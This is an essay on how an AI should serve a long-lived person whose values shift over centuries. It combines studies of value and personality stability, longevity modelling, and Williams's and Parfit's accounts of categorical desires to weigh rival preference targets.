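# Aligning AI to people whose values may change over centuries

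## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that most of the field treats a person's preferences as fixed targets that a system only has to infer and satisfy. That is probably close enough for a short job. But suppose Ines, a woman of thirty, asks an AI to manage her money, medical care and land for the next several hundred years. She cares about wild places more than almost anything, and she tells the AI to buy woodland and never let anyone build on it. By two hundred, she has come to care about company and the town where her descendants live, and she wants the woods cleared so that the town can grow.

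Which Ines's preferences should the AI serve? She gave the instruction at thirty because she expected to live a long time. The Ines who is alive now, at two hundred, is asking it to clear the woods. At four hundred, she may wish that nobody had touched the trees. The question is harder because the AI has talked with her every day for 170 years and chosen much of what she read. If it helped change her mind, then by clearing the woods it would partly be acting on preferences it had shaped.

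The same puzzle arises over much shorter periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied people whose moral choices shifted within two weeks, and asked whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some average. They answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from new values. To apply that answer, we need to know what a value is and how a change of value differs from other changes of mind.

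### Preferences, values and selves

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another at a particular time. For example, Ines at thirty prefers standing woods to a larger town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, which calling a thing "good" does not do.

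The words "at a time" matter. Logicians usually take it as part of the meaning of preference that nobody can prefer A to B and also B to A:

$$A \succ B \rightarrow \neg (B \succ A)$$

Ines does not break this rule, which covers a single ranking held at a single time. She prefers the woods at thirty and the town at two hundred, and would contradict herself only if she held both preferences at once. So the AI has no incoherence to correct, but the logic of preference also doesn't help it choose between the two rankings.

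Many economists use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, argue instead that preferences are states of mind that cause choices and can therefore explain them. This matters for an assistant, which sees purchases and instructions and has to infer the preferences behind them. If preferences were only patterns of choice, there would be nothing behind the choices for the assistant to get wrong. Ines's preferences would also be the same whether she ordered her woods cut down because she had stopped caring about woodland or because she had learned that the trees were diseased. That seems a good reason to side with Strohmaier and Messerli here.

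A value is a lasting standard from which many of a person's preferences follow. Ines's care for wild places leads to preferences about land, holidays, politics and food. Kanwal and Tran sort what people want into four layers: momentary urges, goals adopted as means to something else, long-term commitments about who one is, and abstract standards such as security or benevolence. The last two fit the definition of a value. Urges don't fit because they pass too quickly, and goals adopted as means don't fit because people swap one for another without caring any less about the end.

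Strohmaier and Messerli have a related notion, the fundamental preference, which rests on no other preference the person holds. If you keep asking someone why she prefers one thing to another, at some point she will say she just does. Unlike a value, which has to last and have consequences, a fundamental preference can be trivial. Somebody can simply like David Bowie more than the Backstreet Boys, and very little else in her life will follow from it.

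A preference target is a rule stating which preferences, held by whom and when, an AI should satisfy. "Do what Ines asks today" and "do what Ines asked at thirty" are two such rules, and researchers have written several rules of this kind as formulas. Developers choose a target even if they don't think of it that way. Keswani and colleagues note that the standard approach to building a morally aligned AI collects people's moral preferences once. If a system keeps using those answers for years, its target is in effect "satisfy what these people preferred on the day of the survey".

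A self is a person during a period of life in which their values stay roughly the same. Ines the conservationist and Ines the town-builder are two selves, but the term does not presuppose that they are two people. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person is a succession of overlapping selves, related more or less closely by such things as memory and character, and that it may be as rational to discount one's own future preferences as to discount another person's. Counting selves can be useful even to someone who rejects his view. The count will be rough because values often drift, and if they drift slowly enough, there is no obvious place to divide one self from the next.

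### What counts as a change of value

Many changes in a person's preferences are not changes in her values. Some come from changes in belief. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she loses the belief, even though she still wants healthy teeth. Others come from moods and bodily states. Hunger, for example, alters how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, but the effect ends once they eat. Circumstances can also change preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that scarcity pulls people towards immediate relief, so Ines might ask the AI to sell some woodland during a bad decade while caring about it as much as ever. Her change at two hundred is a change in values. She still knows everything about the woods that she knew at thirty, and she is rested and rich, but they no longer matter much to her.

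A rough test of whether a person's values have changed is to restore her old belief, mood or bank balance and see whether the old preference returns. If it does, the value was there all along. But it may not return, because circumstances that last long enough can change values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that people who grow up with scarcity tend to put conformity and security first, while people who grow up in stable conditions give more room to autonomy and self-expression. Giving money to a fifty-year-old who grew up with scarcity probably won't undo those priorities. So circumstances, and presumably new information too, can help cause a change of value, meaning a change in the standard itself.

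From the outside the cases can look identical. Strohmaier and Messerli use the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Put the worth of getting in at 20, the worth of wasted effort at −10 and the worth of not applying at 0, and let her chance of acceptance be 40%. Her expected utility, meaning the worth of each outcome weighted by its probability, is then

$$0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times (-10) = 2$$

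which is better than 0, so she applies. Now lower her estimate of the chance to 30%. The sum becomes 6 − 7 = −1, and she stays at home. Or leave the chance at 40% and suppose that she has come to care less about university, so that a place is worth only 10 to her. The sum is 4 − 6 = −2, and she stays at home again. An assistant that watches her behaviour sees the same switch both times. If her estimate was too gloomy, the assistant can help by correcting it. If she has lost interest, it will go on sending her encouraging admissions statistics that she has no use for.

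People may sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons. Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up repeatedly. The 404 people whose answers they analysed changed their response to a repeated pair around 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Tiredness and inattention could cause many of these changes.

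Noise probably doesn't explain all of the change, however. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Pure noise should produce about the same disagreement at any distance. Some participants seem to have moved to simpler rules that took fewer facts about the patients into account. They may have made a considered judgement about what matters, or they may just have been tired of the survey after a couple of hundred choices about kidneys. It is hard to tell which from the choices alone, and an AI that learns only from choices has the same difficulty.

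### Why centuries

The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, but one reason to discuss a client like Ines is the hope that AI itself will transform medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive. He assumes that a successful launch would bring rejuvenation medicine that would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country. He estimates the resulting life expectancy at around 1,400 years.

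The arithmetic is short. Healthy people in their early twenties die at a rate of about 0.05–0.08% a year. If the risk stays constant for life, the expected number of remaining years is one divided by the yearly risk. With a risk of 0.07% that gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,430, which Bostrom rounds down. The chance of surviving another $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = e^{-t/1400}$$

At this risk, about 70% of people would survive 500 years and about 49% would survive 1,000. Half would die within roughly 970 years, but a few very long lives raise the average to 1,400. The average is sensitive to the yearly risk, and would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 years at 0.08%.

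All of this is Bostrom's modelling assumption, not a forecast, though he considers it conservative because superintelligence might also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. Existing trends do not point to anything like it. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries and projects that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will reach a life expectancy of 100. Even a cure for most of ageing might not be enough. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mutations building up in body cells would by themselves limit the median lifespan to between 146 and 194 years, with the brain and heart as the main limiting organs.

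Even 150 years would be enough to cause problems for Ines's AI. A longer life gives small shifts more time to add up, and an early instruction binds more selves. Suppose, for illustration, that a self lasts forty years. A normal adult life then has room for one or two selves, while a life of 1,400 years has room for 35. Ines's order about the woods came from the first of those 35.

People might not want to live that long. Bostrom discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, that about seventy years are enough for a full life and more add little. He suspects that people who find it attractive are picturing the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, and that restored health would change their minds. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is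 decent evidence that sick old people want another year, but much weaker evidence about whether people would want another thousand.

### Three kinds of life

Bostrom's assumption gives Ines a long but finite life that she could presumably choose to end, not immortality. Efimov and colleagues remark that populations which do not age "are not immortal", and the survival formula shows why. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of still being alive goes to zero as the years go on. Immortality would mean that no accident could kill her and that she could not choose to end her life, and no medicine on Bostrom's list would do that. Even without new medicine, AI could change a person's values so fast that in eighty or ninety years she goes through as many selves as she would otherwise have gone through in centuries.

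Different arguments assume different kinds of long life. Bernard Williams's argument that immortality would become unbearably boring is strongest against a life that cannot end. If Ines can choose to stop living, the prospect of boredom gives her a reason to stop when it comes, but a much weaker reason to refuse the first five hundred years. An endless life also creates a problem for dividing an AI's concern equally among all of a person's selves, because there could be infinitely many of them, and each one's share would then be zero.

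A long life, even a finite one, is enough to raise doubts about whether Ines at five hundred is still the person who gave the order, and whether that order should bind her. By then, her memories and character may have changed too much. Milder versions of these doubts come up in ordinary lives, whenever someone regrets a promise she made at twenty.

The worry that an AI might shape the wants it is supposed to serve also applies to people with ordinary lifespans, provided an AI can change their values in that time. Kanwal and Tran give the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend. The example is recognisable, but it is only an illustration and concerns a taste rather than a value. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another,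 short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

These effects are real, but a conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened, and a view on policy may rest on beliefs about what the policy would do. A person can give up either and keep all her values. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI can change minds, but leave open whether it can change values, or how fast. An assistant that talks with someone daily for sixty years has far more opportunity to influence her than any experimenter has had. But to work out how much of the resulting change the assistant caused, we would need to know how much her values would have changed without it.

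## How much people's values change within a normal lifetime

Psychologists often measure how people's values change with Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. People rate how important each value is to them, and the ratings form their value profile. Ines's love of wild places would show up mostly under universalism, which covers care for nature, and her later attachment to her town under benevolence.

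Ideally, researchers would measure the same people's values every ten years throughout their lives, but most of the evidence is less direct. Some researchers ask people to remember or predict changes in their values. Others track personality, meaning characteristic ways of behaving, such as how sociable or diligent someone is. Personality is an imperfect stand-in for values, because a diligent person can stay diligent while changing her mind about what is worth the effort.

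### Do people see change coming?

People seem to underestimate how much their values will change, which gives some reason to doubt a 30-year-old's prediction of what she will want at two hundred. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson had 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rate the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Some participants then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover the decade from 30 to 40. The older group remembered more change than the younger group predicted. The gap narrowed with age but was still there among people over fifty.

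The 40-year-olds may misremember how much they changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, the two tests agreed at 0.52. In their own sample, remembered and current scores agreed at 0.51, and predicted and current scores at 0.65. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the survey used a different personality questionnaire, and that the study of values had no such check.

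The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects to move 15 points in ten years but has no idea in which direction. His best prediction is therefore 50, halfway between 35 and 65. That looks like a prediction of no change, although he expects to change. Readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed some of the data with this in mind, and the illusion largely disappeared.

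Quoidbach and colleagues have a partial answer. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, which avoids the question of direction. People still predicted less change than they remembered. I think this is their best evidence, though it relies on memory, and changing "as a person" could mean many things.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) tracked 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, instead of relying on their memories. They measured personality and Schwartz's values in both groups. Across all their measures, actual change exceeded predicted change by about 0.7 standard deviations and remembered change by about 0.5. However, the size of these gaps is hard to trust, because Ellenberg's objection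 applies here too and any carelessness in filling in the forms counts as actual change.

On average, participants expected their scores to rise on traits and values that most people are glad to have more of, but on most measures about as many people declined as improved. Ines at thirty might therefore foresee that she will care more about her family, but be slower to foresee that she will care less about the woods. The participants were only about 22 years old, though, and older people may be more realistic.

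Researchers also disagree about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three waves of an American survey with 2,390 participants. It found that 38% had predicted the amount of change correctly, 36% had predicted too little and 26% too much, and concluded that most people do not underestimate change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the survey and concluded that people do underestimate it. Even in Harris and Busseri's figures, more people predicted too little change than too much.

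A country's average concern for nature could hold steady while one person stops caring about woodland and a neighbour starts. The reply makes a similar point about life satisfaction, which is not a value, by comparing people to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly changes even though each one goes up and down all day.

### Sixty years of personality

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants, and estimated how average scores change between the ages of 15 and 90. Average conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15, and average extraversion was 0.78 lower. Members of the public had rated personality traits among the most fixed of 25 characteristics, but in the surveys the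 traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more.

One of the 32 variables, the importance people give to religion, comes close to being a value. It rises by 0.35 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, and its yearly changes, counting both rises and falls, add up to less than those of any other variable. This doesn't show that values are steadier than personality, because these are averages, which would look just as steady if many people became religious while many others lost their religion.

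Researchers test whether people stay the same relative to one another by correlating the same people's scores at two ages. A correlation near 1 means that those who scored high early also score high later, and 0 means that the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings of the same people's personalities made 63 years apart. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated about 1,200 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. At 77, 174 of the pupils rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The correlations between the teachers' ratings and the later ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

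The ratings may understate how much of a person's character at 14 lasts to 77, because they used one question per characteristic and teachers may see different things from spouses and friends. Even at 77, people's self-ratings correlated with other people's ratings of them at only 0.26 to 0.48. When Harris and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between raters, the estimate for stability of moods rose to 0.26. The estimate for conscientiousness was 0.22, just short of statistical significance.

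Fourteen is also an early age to start measuring personality. Harris and colleagues cite a study that tested Harvard graduates at about 22 and again at about 67, and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.38 on three traits. Another study retested middle-aged men thirty years later, when they were 77 on average, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.74 across 13 scales. So adults seem to keep some of their personality for at least 45 years.

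### Two weeks of moral choices

Researchers can collect far more answers per person over days than over decades, but then they have to separate changes in people's values from random variation in their answers. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues described each hypothetical patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

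The six repeated pairs appeared twice in every session, and the 6–20% of answers that changed includes changes within a session as well as between sessions. People's moral values rarely change in the roughly 22 minutes a session took, so some of the changed answers are almost certainly noise.

People changed their answers more often on pairs that were close calls by their own standards, and also if they weighed many features or took longer to answer. This makes sense if a small fluctuation in attention can change a close decision. In that case, an AI can infer from a changed answer that the person found the choice hard, but very little about whether her values have changed.

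The researchers then sorted participants by how often they changed their answers to repeated pairs, and separately by how much the simple decision rules fitted to each of their sessions differed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | They also simplified, from a more complex start |
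| Changeable | Steady | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Changeable | Shifting | 153 | The weight they gave to different features moved a lot |

The simpler rules of the 196 people in the top two rows could reflect either judgement or fatigue. The 153 people in the bottom row look noisiest, and they answered faster than the 55 above them. But they may also not have formed a view about kidneys yet.

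Asking people for their reasons would help, but probably not enough. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with steady answers used few features but said that more had influenced them, so their explanations matched their choices less well than other participants' did.

All this affected the AI models that the researchers trained on the answers. They trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the bottom row than for the 147 in the top row. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. It made more errors than the small networks in every group, and the gap between those two groups was 5 points.

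The researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people, errors clearly grew with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. This again suggests that their answers drifted as well as being noisy, either because their moral views changed or because their patience did. Retraining on recent answers is a good response to drifting views, but if the answers are merely noisy, it discards older data that would have helped average out the noise.

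### From decades to centuries

Suppose that a person's value profiles ten years apart typically correlate at 0.7. This is an assumption for illustration. Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memory and prediction for values, and Molouki and colleagues followed people for a year at most, so neither supplies the real figure. If each decade's profile depends only on the one before, and the pace of change never varies, the correlation after $t$ years is

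$$r(t) = 0.7^{t/10}$$

After a century this comes to $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, so Ines's profile at 30 would be almost useless for predicting her profile at 130.

Now suppose that part of the profile never changes, enough to keep the correlation from ever falling below 0.4, while the rest fades by half every decade:

$$r(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^{t/10}$$

This formula also gives 0.7 after ten years, but then the curve levels off.

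| Years apart | Change simply compounds | Part of the profile is permanent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.00002 | 0.40 |

The two curves differ by only 0.06 after twenty years, a gap that would be easy to miss in a modest study, but after a century a person whose values followed one curve would be very different from a person whose values followed the other.

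Simple compounding also wrongly counts the questionnaire's measurement error again every decade. When Molouki and colleagues gave people a five-item personality test twice, two weeks apart, the scores correlated at about 0.8. Personality hardly changes in two weeks, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise. If a values questionnaire were equally noisy, a measured correlation of 0.7 over a decade would correspond to a true one of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Compounding the corrected figure over a century gives 0.26 instead of 0.03, without assuming that any part of the profile is permanent.

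Among adults, personality correlations seem to fall more slowly over time than simple compounding predicts. Compounding the American survey's ten-year correlation of 0.52 gives about 0.05 after 45 years, whereas the Harvard graduates' correlations were 0.19 to 0.38. The comparison is loose, because the tests and the people were different. The Scottish correlations are about as low as compounding predicts, but they start in adolescence and rely on crude ratings. I think the adult evidence deserves more weight, though it doesn't show whether the correlation levels off or just takes longer to reach zero.

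Even if the correlation does level off, Ines may not have kept what was distinctive about her. If most people rank benevolence above power, two strangers' value profiles will correlate to some extent. At three hundred, Ines could resemble her younger self in the ways most people resemble each other, but have lost her love of wild places entirely.

No existing study can show how much people's values change at age three hundred, partly because nobody has lived that long. Quoidbach and colleagues found that older people reported and predicted less change in their values. If this is because they have had time to work out what matters to them, Ines's values should keep settling. But if their values change less because their bodies and careers are winding down, rejuvenation might make hers change as fast as a twenty-year-old's again. Today's data can't separate these explanations, because everyone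 who has lived for sixty years also has a sixty-year-old body.

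## Categorical desires as reasons to go on living

At thirty, Ines wants to have a warm house in winter, get painless dental care and see her young oaks grow tall. An AI could record all three as preferences and try to satisfy them, but only the wish to see the oaks gives her a reason to be alive in a century. If she died tomorrow, she would no longer need a warm house or dental care, but she would never see the oaks grown tall.

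Bernard Williams distinguished categorical from conditional desires in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), where he argues that death is normally a misfortune and also that living for ever would be unbearable. He needed the distinction for the first claim. Followers of Epicurus held that death harms nobody, because the dead want nothing and so nothing can frustrate them. Williams replied, as Gorman explains in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), that anyone who wants something has some reason to resist whatever would stop her getting it, as death often would. But some desires, the conditional ones, give her no reason to resist death, because she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive.

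### The man deciding whether to live

Williams imagines a man who foresees something terrible and is considering suicide. The man asks whether he wants to go through what lies ahead. He may also want a cigarette, or want to wash the dishes piling up in the sink, to use examples from Scripter's *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, but neither desire can help him decide. He wants clean dishes tomorrow only on the assumption that he will be alive then, and whether he will be is what he is trying to settle. Williams calls these conditional desires.

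Suppose the man decides to go on living. Williams argues that some desire must have led him to that decision, and that it can't have depended on the assumption that he would be alive, because he had stopped taking that for granted. This is a categorical desire. The man may want to see his daughter grow up or to finish a book.

The argument depends on the assumption that a desire keeps the man going. But he might carry on out of fear or habit, or because he once promised his brother he would. Williams allows the desire to be "general or inchoate", which probably covers most of these cases, but the vaguer the desire, the less we can learn from it about what the man is living for.

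Most people never do this calculation. Williams thought that happy people still have many categorical desires, and that because of these desires they don't ask whether to go on living. If he was right, an assistant that waits for Ines to mention what she lives for may not find out for a long time.

### Ground projects

In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams turned from single desires to the pursuits they belong to, which he called ground projects. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, lists four features of a ground project: it is closely related to the person's existence, gives his life a meaning and a reason, propels him into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. A ground project need not be selfish. It can demand self-sacrifice or consist of an involvement with one other person.

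The philosopher Susan Wolf dislikes the word "project" because it suggests a task that one takes on and completes. People don't usually take on a friendship or hope to complete one. Scripter replies that Williams used the word broadly enough to include relationships, which seems right, since one of Williams's examples is a man saving his wife.

According to Williams, a person usually has a whole network of such projects. Losing one of them need not make him want to die, but losing all or most of them would take the meaning out of his life. So if fire destroyed Ines's woodland, she might go on living because of her sister and her unfinished history of the valley. Over two hundred years, she could replace every project in the network while always having something to live for.

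Williams held that morality is too demanding if it requires people to give up their ground projects, the things that make their lives worth living. Some critics object that a ground project can be evil. This objection matters for an AI assistant too, because a man may live for revenge, and the fact that revenge keeps him going is no reason to help him get it.

Williams also considered how little a person needs to want in order to have a reason to go on living. He accepted that humanity would wither if the drive to stay alive were not stronger than people's reasons for staying alive. But he argued that someone seriously asking whether to go on can't settle the question just by wanting to live. That person has to want something else, even if it is only "that future desires of mine will be born and satisfied".

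A widower who has lost interest in everything he used to care about may still hope to care about something again, even if he can't say what. The desires he later forms may all be conditional, such as wanting a good dinner when he is hungry, and no future dinner by itself gives him a reason to live until then. But his present hope of having and satisfying such desires can give him a reason to go on living.

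Over centuries, this hope has an advantage over a love of woodland because it doesn't depend on any particular value lasting. But it gives an AI assistant almost no guidance. The assistant could technically fulfil it by getting the widower to want whatever is easiest to supply.

### Strong desires, plans and wishes about what happens after death

A categorical desire need not be strong. A man with a kidney stone may want the pain to stop more than he has ever wanted anything, but that desire gives him no reason to be alive next week. Mild curiosity about how his granddaughter turns out does give him a reason, though perhaps a small one. So an AI can't identify Ines's categorical desires by measuring how badly she wants things.

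A categorical desire also doesn't have to be part of a plan. The widower has a reason to go on living but no plan. Gorman gives an example of the reverse, in which someone wants to keep wearing youthful clothes if he lives into his nineties. He could save up for the clothes and choose a tailor without having any reason to reach ninety.

Tests for categorical desires can disagree about wishes for what happens after one's death. One of the strongest desires Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is that Venice should never be destroyed, and he has it whether or not he will be there to see the city. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) reads Williams as talking about desires that we want satisfied whether or not we are alive, so it would count this one as categorical. For Gorman, a categorical desire is one that completes the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can…". The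 desire about Venice fails Gorman's test, at least for someone who can do nothing to protect the city. Wanting to see a daughter grow up passes Gorman's test but fails the other one, because a parent must be alive to see it.

It seems best to call a desire categorical if it isn't merely conditional on the person being alive, and then to ask separately whether staying alive would help to fulfil it. Both examples then qualify, but the parent has to live to get what she wants, and Parfit may not need to. Ines can leave the woods to a good trust and die content if she only wants them to stand, but she has to stay alive if she wants to look after them herself.

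### Desires that lapse when the person loses them

Parfit was interested in a different condition. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person cares about fulfilling them only while she still has them. For example, she may now want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit thinks this is natural for many desires that we expect to enjoy fulfilling, because we won't enjoy it once the desire has gone.

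Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares. Similarly, from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to want something else.

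One can sort such cases by asking the person, while she still has the desire, whether she wants the thing even if she later stops wanting it. Whether she wants it only on the assumption that she will be alive is a different question, and both can be asked about any desire.

| | Lapses if she loses interest | Holds even if she loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional on being alive** | To swim when the moon rises | Never to gamble again as long as she lives, even if she stops seeing the harm in it |
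| **Categorical** | To finish her history of the valley, unless it stops mattering to her | To keep the woods standing and be one of their protectors, whatever she later comes to feel |

The combination at the bottom left is possible because dying and losing interest are different ways to stop wanting something. Ines can want to finish the history unless she loses interest in it, without adding "or unless I die". Although death would end her caring about anything, it wouldn't cancel this desire in the way that losing interest would, so the desire can still be a reason to avoid dying.

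Parfit's discussion leaves room for this, since he considers the view that death puts a person's desires in the past even though the person hasn't changed their mind. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, defends him on a related point, arguing that Parfit can hold that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about without having to accept that it doesn't matter how events after their deaths affect their desires.

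### Is the distinction clear, and does it matter?

The same thing can be the object of a categorical or a conditional desire. Connie Rosati makes this criticism of Williams, and Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), illustrates it with the desire to finish one's book. One writer lives to finish her book, while another wants to finish hers because, as long as she is alive, she would rather not leave a job half done. The desires play different roles for the two writers, particularly in whether they would count for anything if the writer were deciding whether to go on living. Gorman adds that the two categories may overlap.

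This is a good reason not to sort desires by what they are for, with meals on one side and books on the other, but a weaker reason to give up the distinction between categorical and conditional desires. The two writers would respond differently to a serious illness, for example, so it would be useful to know in advance which writer had which kind of desire. But most people have never asked themselves which kind they have, and some of their answers will be guesses.

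Harry Frankfurt thinks that we look for worthwhile projects because we are going to go on living and don't want to be bored, and that Williams gets this backwards when he says we go on living because we have projects. In his view, Williams's account fits only people who are seriously depressed and have "no natural vitality". He points out that when someone fights off an attacker, we can see that she had a reason to do it without knowing about her projects.

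Frankfurt may well be right about what keeps most people alive from day to day, and Williams more or less agreed when he remarked on the drive to stay alive. The self-defence example is less convincing. We don't ask about the woman's projects, but that may be because we assume she has some. And if she herself were asking whether to go on living, telling her about her vitality would not help much, especially if she had lost it. Scripter also notes that in Frankfurt's own theory people live for the final ends that love gives them, and these look a lot like ground projects.

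The most direct challenge comes from people who seem to have no categorical desires left and still find life worth living. Scripter borrows an example from the philosopher Masahiro Morioka, in which a man believes that losing his job would be the end of him. He loses it, despairs, and after a while feels an unexpected joy at being alive. Williams could accept this if the man were happy because he had found a new career, since people often replace their projects. On Scripter's reading, though, the joy comes before any new project and doesn't depend on one.

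Williams could answer that this man, like the widower, hopes to have new desires and satisfy them. That would fit the facts, but if we assume a categorical desire whenever we need to explain why someone is glad to be alive, we risk making the theory true by definition.

In another of Gorman's cases, Eternally Sleeping Beauty has no memory of ever being awake and has never formed a categorical desire. Gorman uses the case for a different purpose, to argue that it would be wrong to call her bored. But it would also be odd to say that she has nothing to gain from waking up. Categorical desires therefore seem to be an important source of reasons to live, though not the only one.

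### Valuing instead of desiring

Mitchell-Yellin accepts Williams's question but thinks the answer does not lie in desires. Elina Makropulos, the opera character in Williams's title, has lived for three hundred years and sees no reason to go on. She may have lost her categorical desires, but Mitchell-Yellin takes Williams to hold that a person survives only if she keeps some of them, so the bored woman would not be Makropulos. Or she may still have those desires but feel detached from them. In that case, having a desire is not enough to give someone a reason to live, and she must also identify with it. Another desire wouldn't help, because she could be just as detached from that one.

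Mitchell-Yellin suggests that the missing element is valuing. To value something is to tend to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see oneself as having reasons to do so, and to want to protect or promote it. Someone who wants a watch should stop wanting it once it is on her wrist, although she may now want to keep it. If she values the watch, she goes on valuing it and is upset when it gets scratched.

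This describes Ines better than a list of desires does. Her desire to buy the woodland ended when she signed the papers, but her care for it had hardly begun. Mitchell-Yellin also distinguishes wanting to protect something from wanting it to be protected. Only the first requires the person to stay alive, and the work of protecting may never be finished.

Mitchell-Yellin imagines an owner who puts her watch in a deposit box and learns from a trustworthy oracle that it will be safe for ever. She still values the watch, but it no longer gives her much reason to stay alive. If a very capable AI assistant made Ines's woods perfectly safe, they too could give her less reason to stay alive. She might prefer an assistant that left her some of the work of protecting them.

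The proposal changes less than it may appear to, because valuing includes desires, and some desires, such as the desire to improve oneself, are open-ended anyway. It also doesn't answer Parfit's question, since people lose values as well as desires, and Ines will have lost this value by the age of two hundred. Its main advantage is that it explains why some desires keep returning after she has satisfied them.

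### A test for preference targets

Suppose that Ines, at age 200, has 1,000 preferences and her AI counts them all equally. It satisfies 995 of them, covering her meals, her travel and the temperature of her bath, but fails on her five categorical desires, which concern her town and her descendants. The AI scores 99.5%, yet Ines may have lost most of her reasons to live another year. Weighting the preferences by strength would help only if her categorical desires were also strong.

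An AI that tried only to minimise frustrated preferences would have no reason to prevent Ines's death if all her desires were conditional, because death doesn't frustrate conditional desires. An AI aligned to her preferences therefore needs some way to recognise the desires that give her a reason to go on living. It also needs to allow for Frankfurt's and Morioka's cases. If an assistant finds no categorical desires in a depressed client, it should not conclude that he has nothing to live for.

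An AI that recognises a categorical desire must still decide how long to serve it. If it always follows what Ines wants today, it will get some of her desires wrong, because it treats her love of the woods like the wish for a moonlight swim. It will also get some wrong if it keeps to the instructions she gave at thirty, because it then treats even a passing enthusiasm the way Parfit treats Venice.

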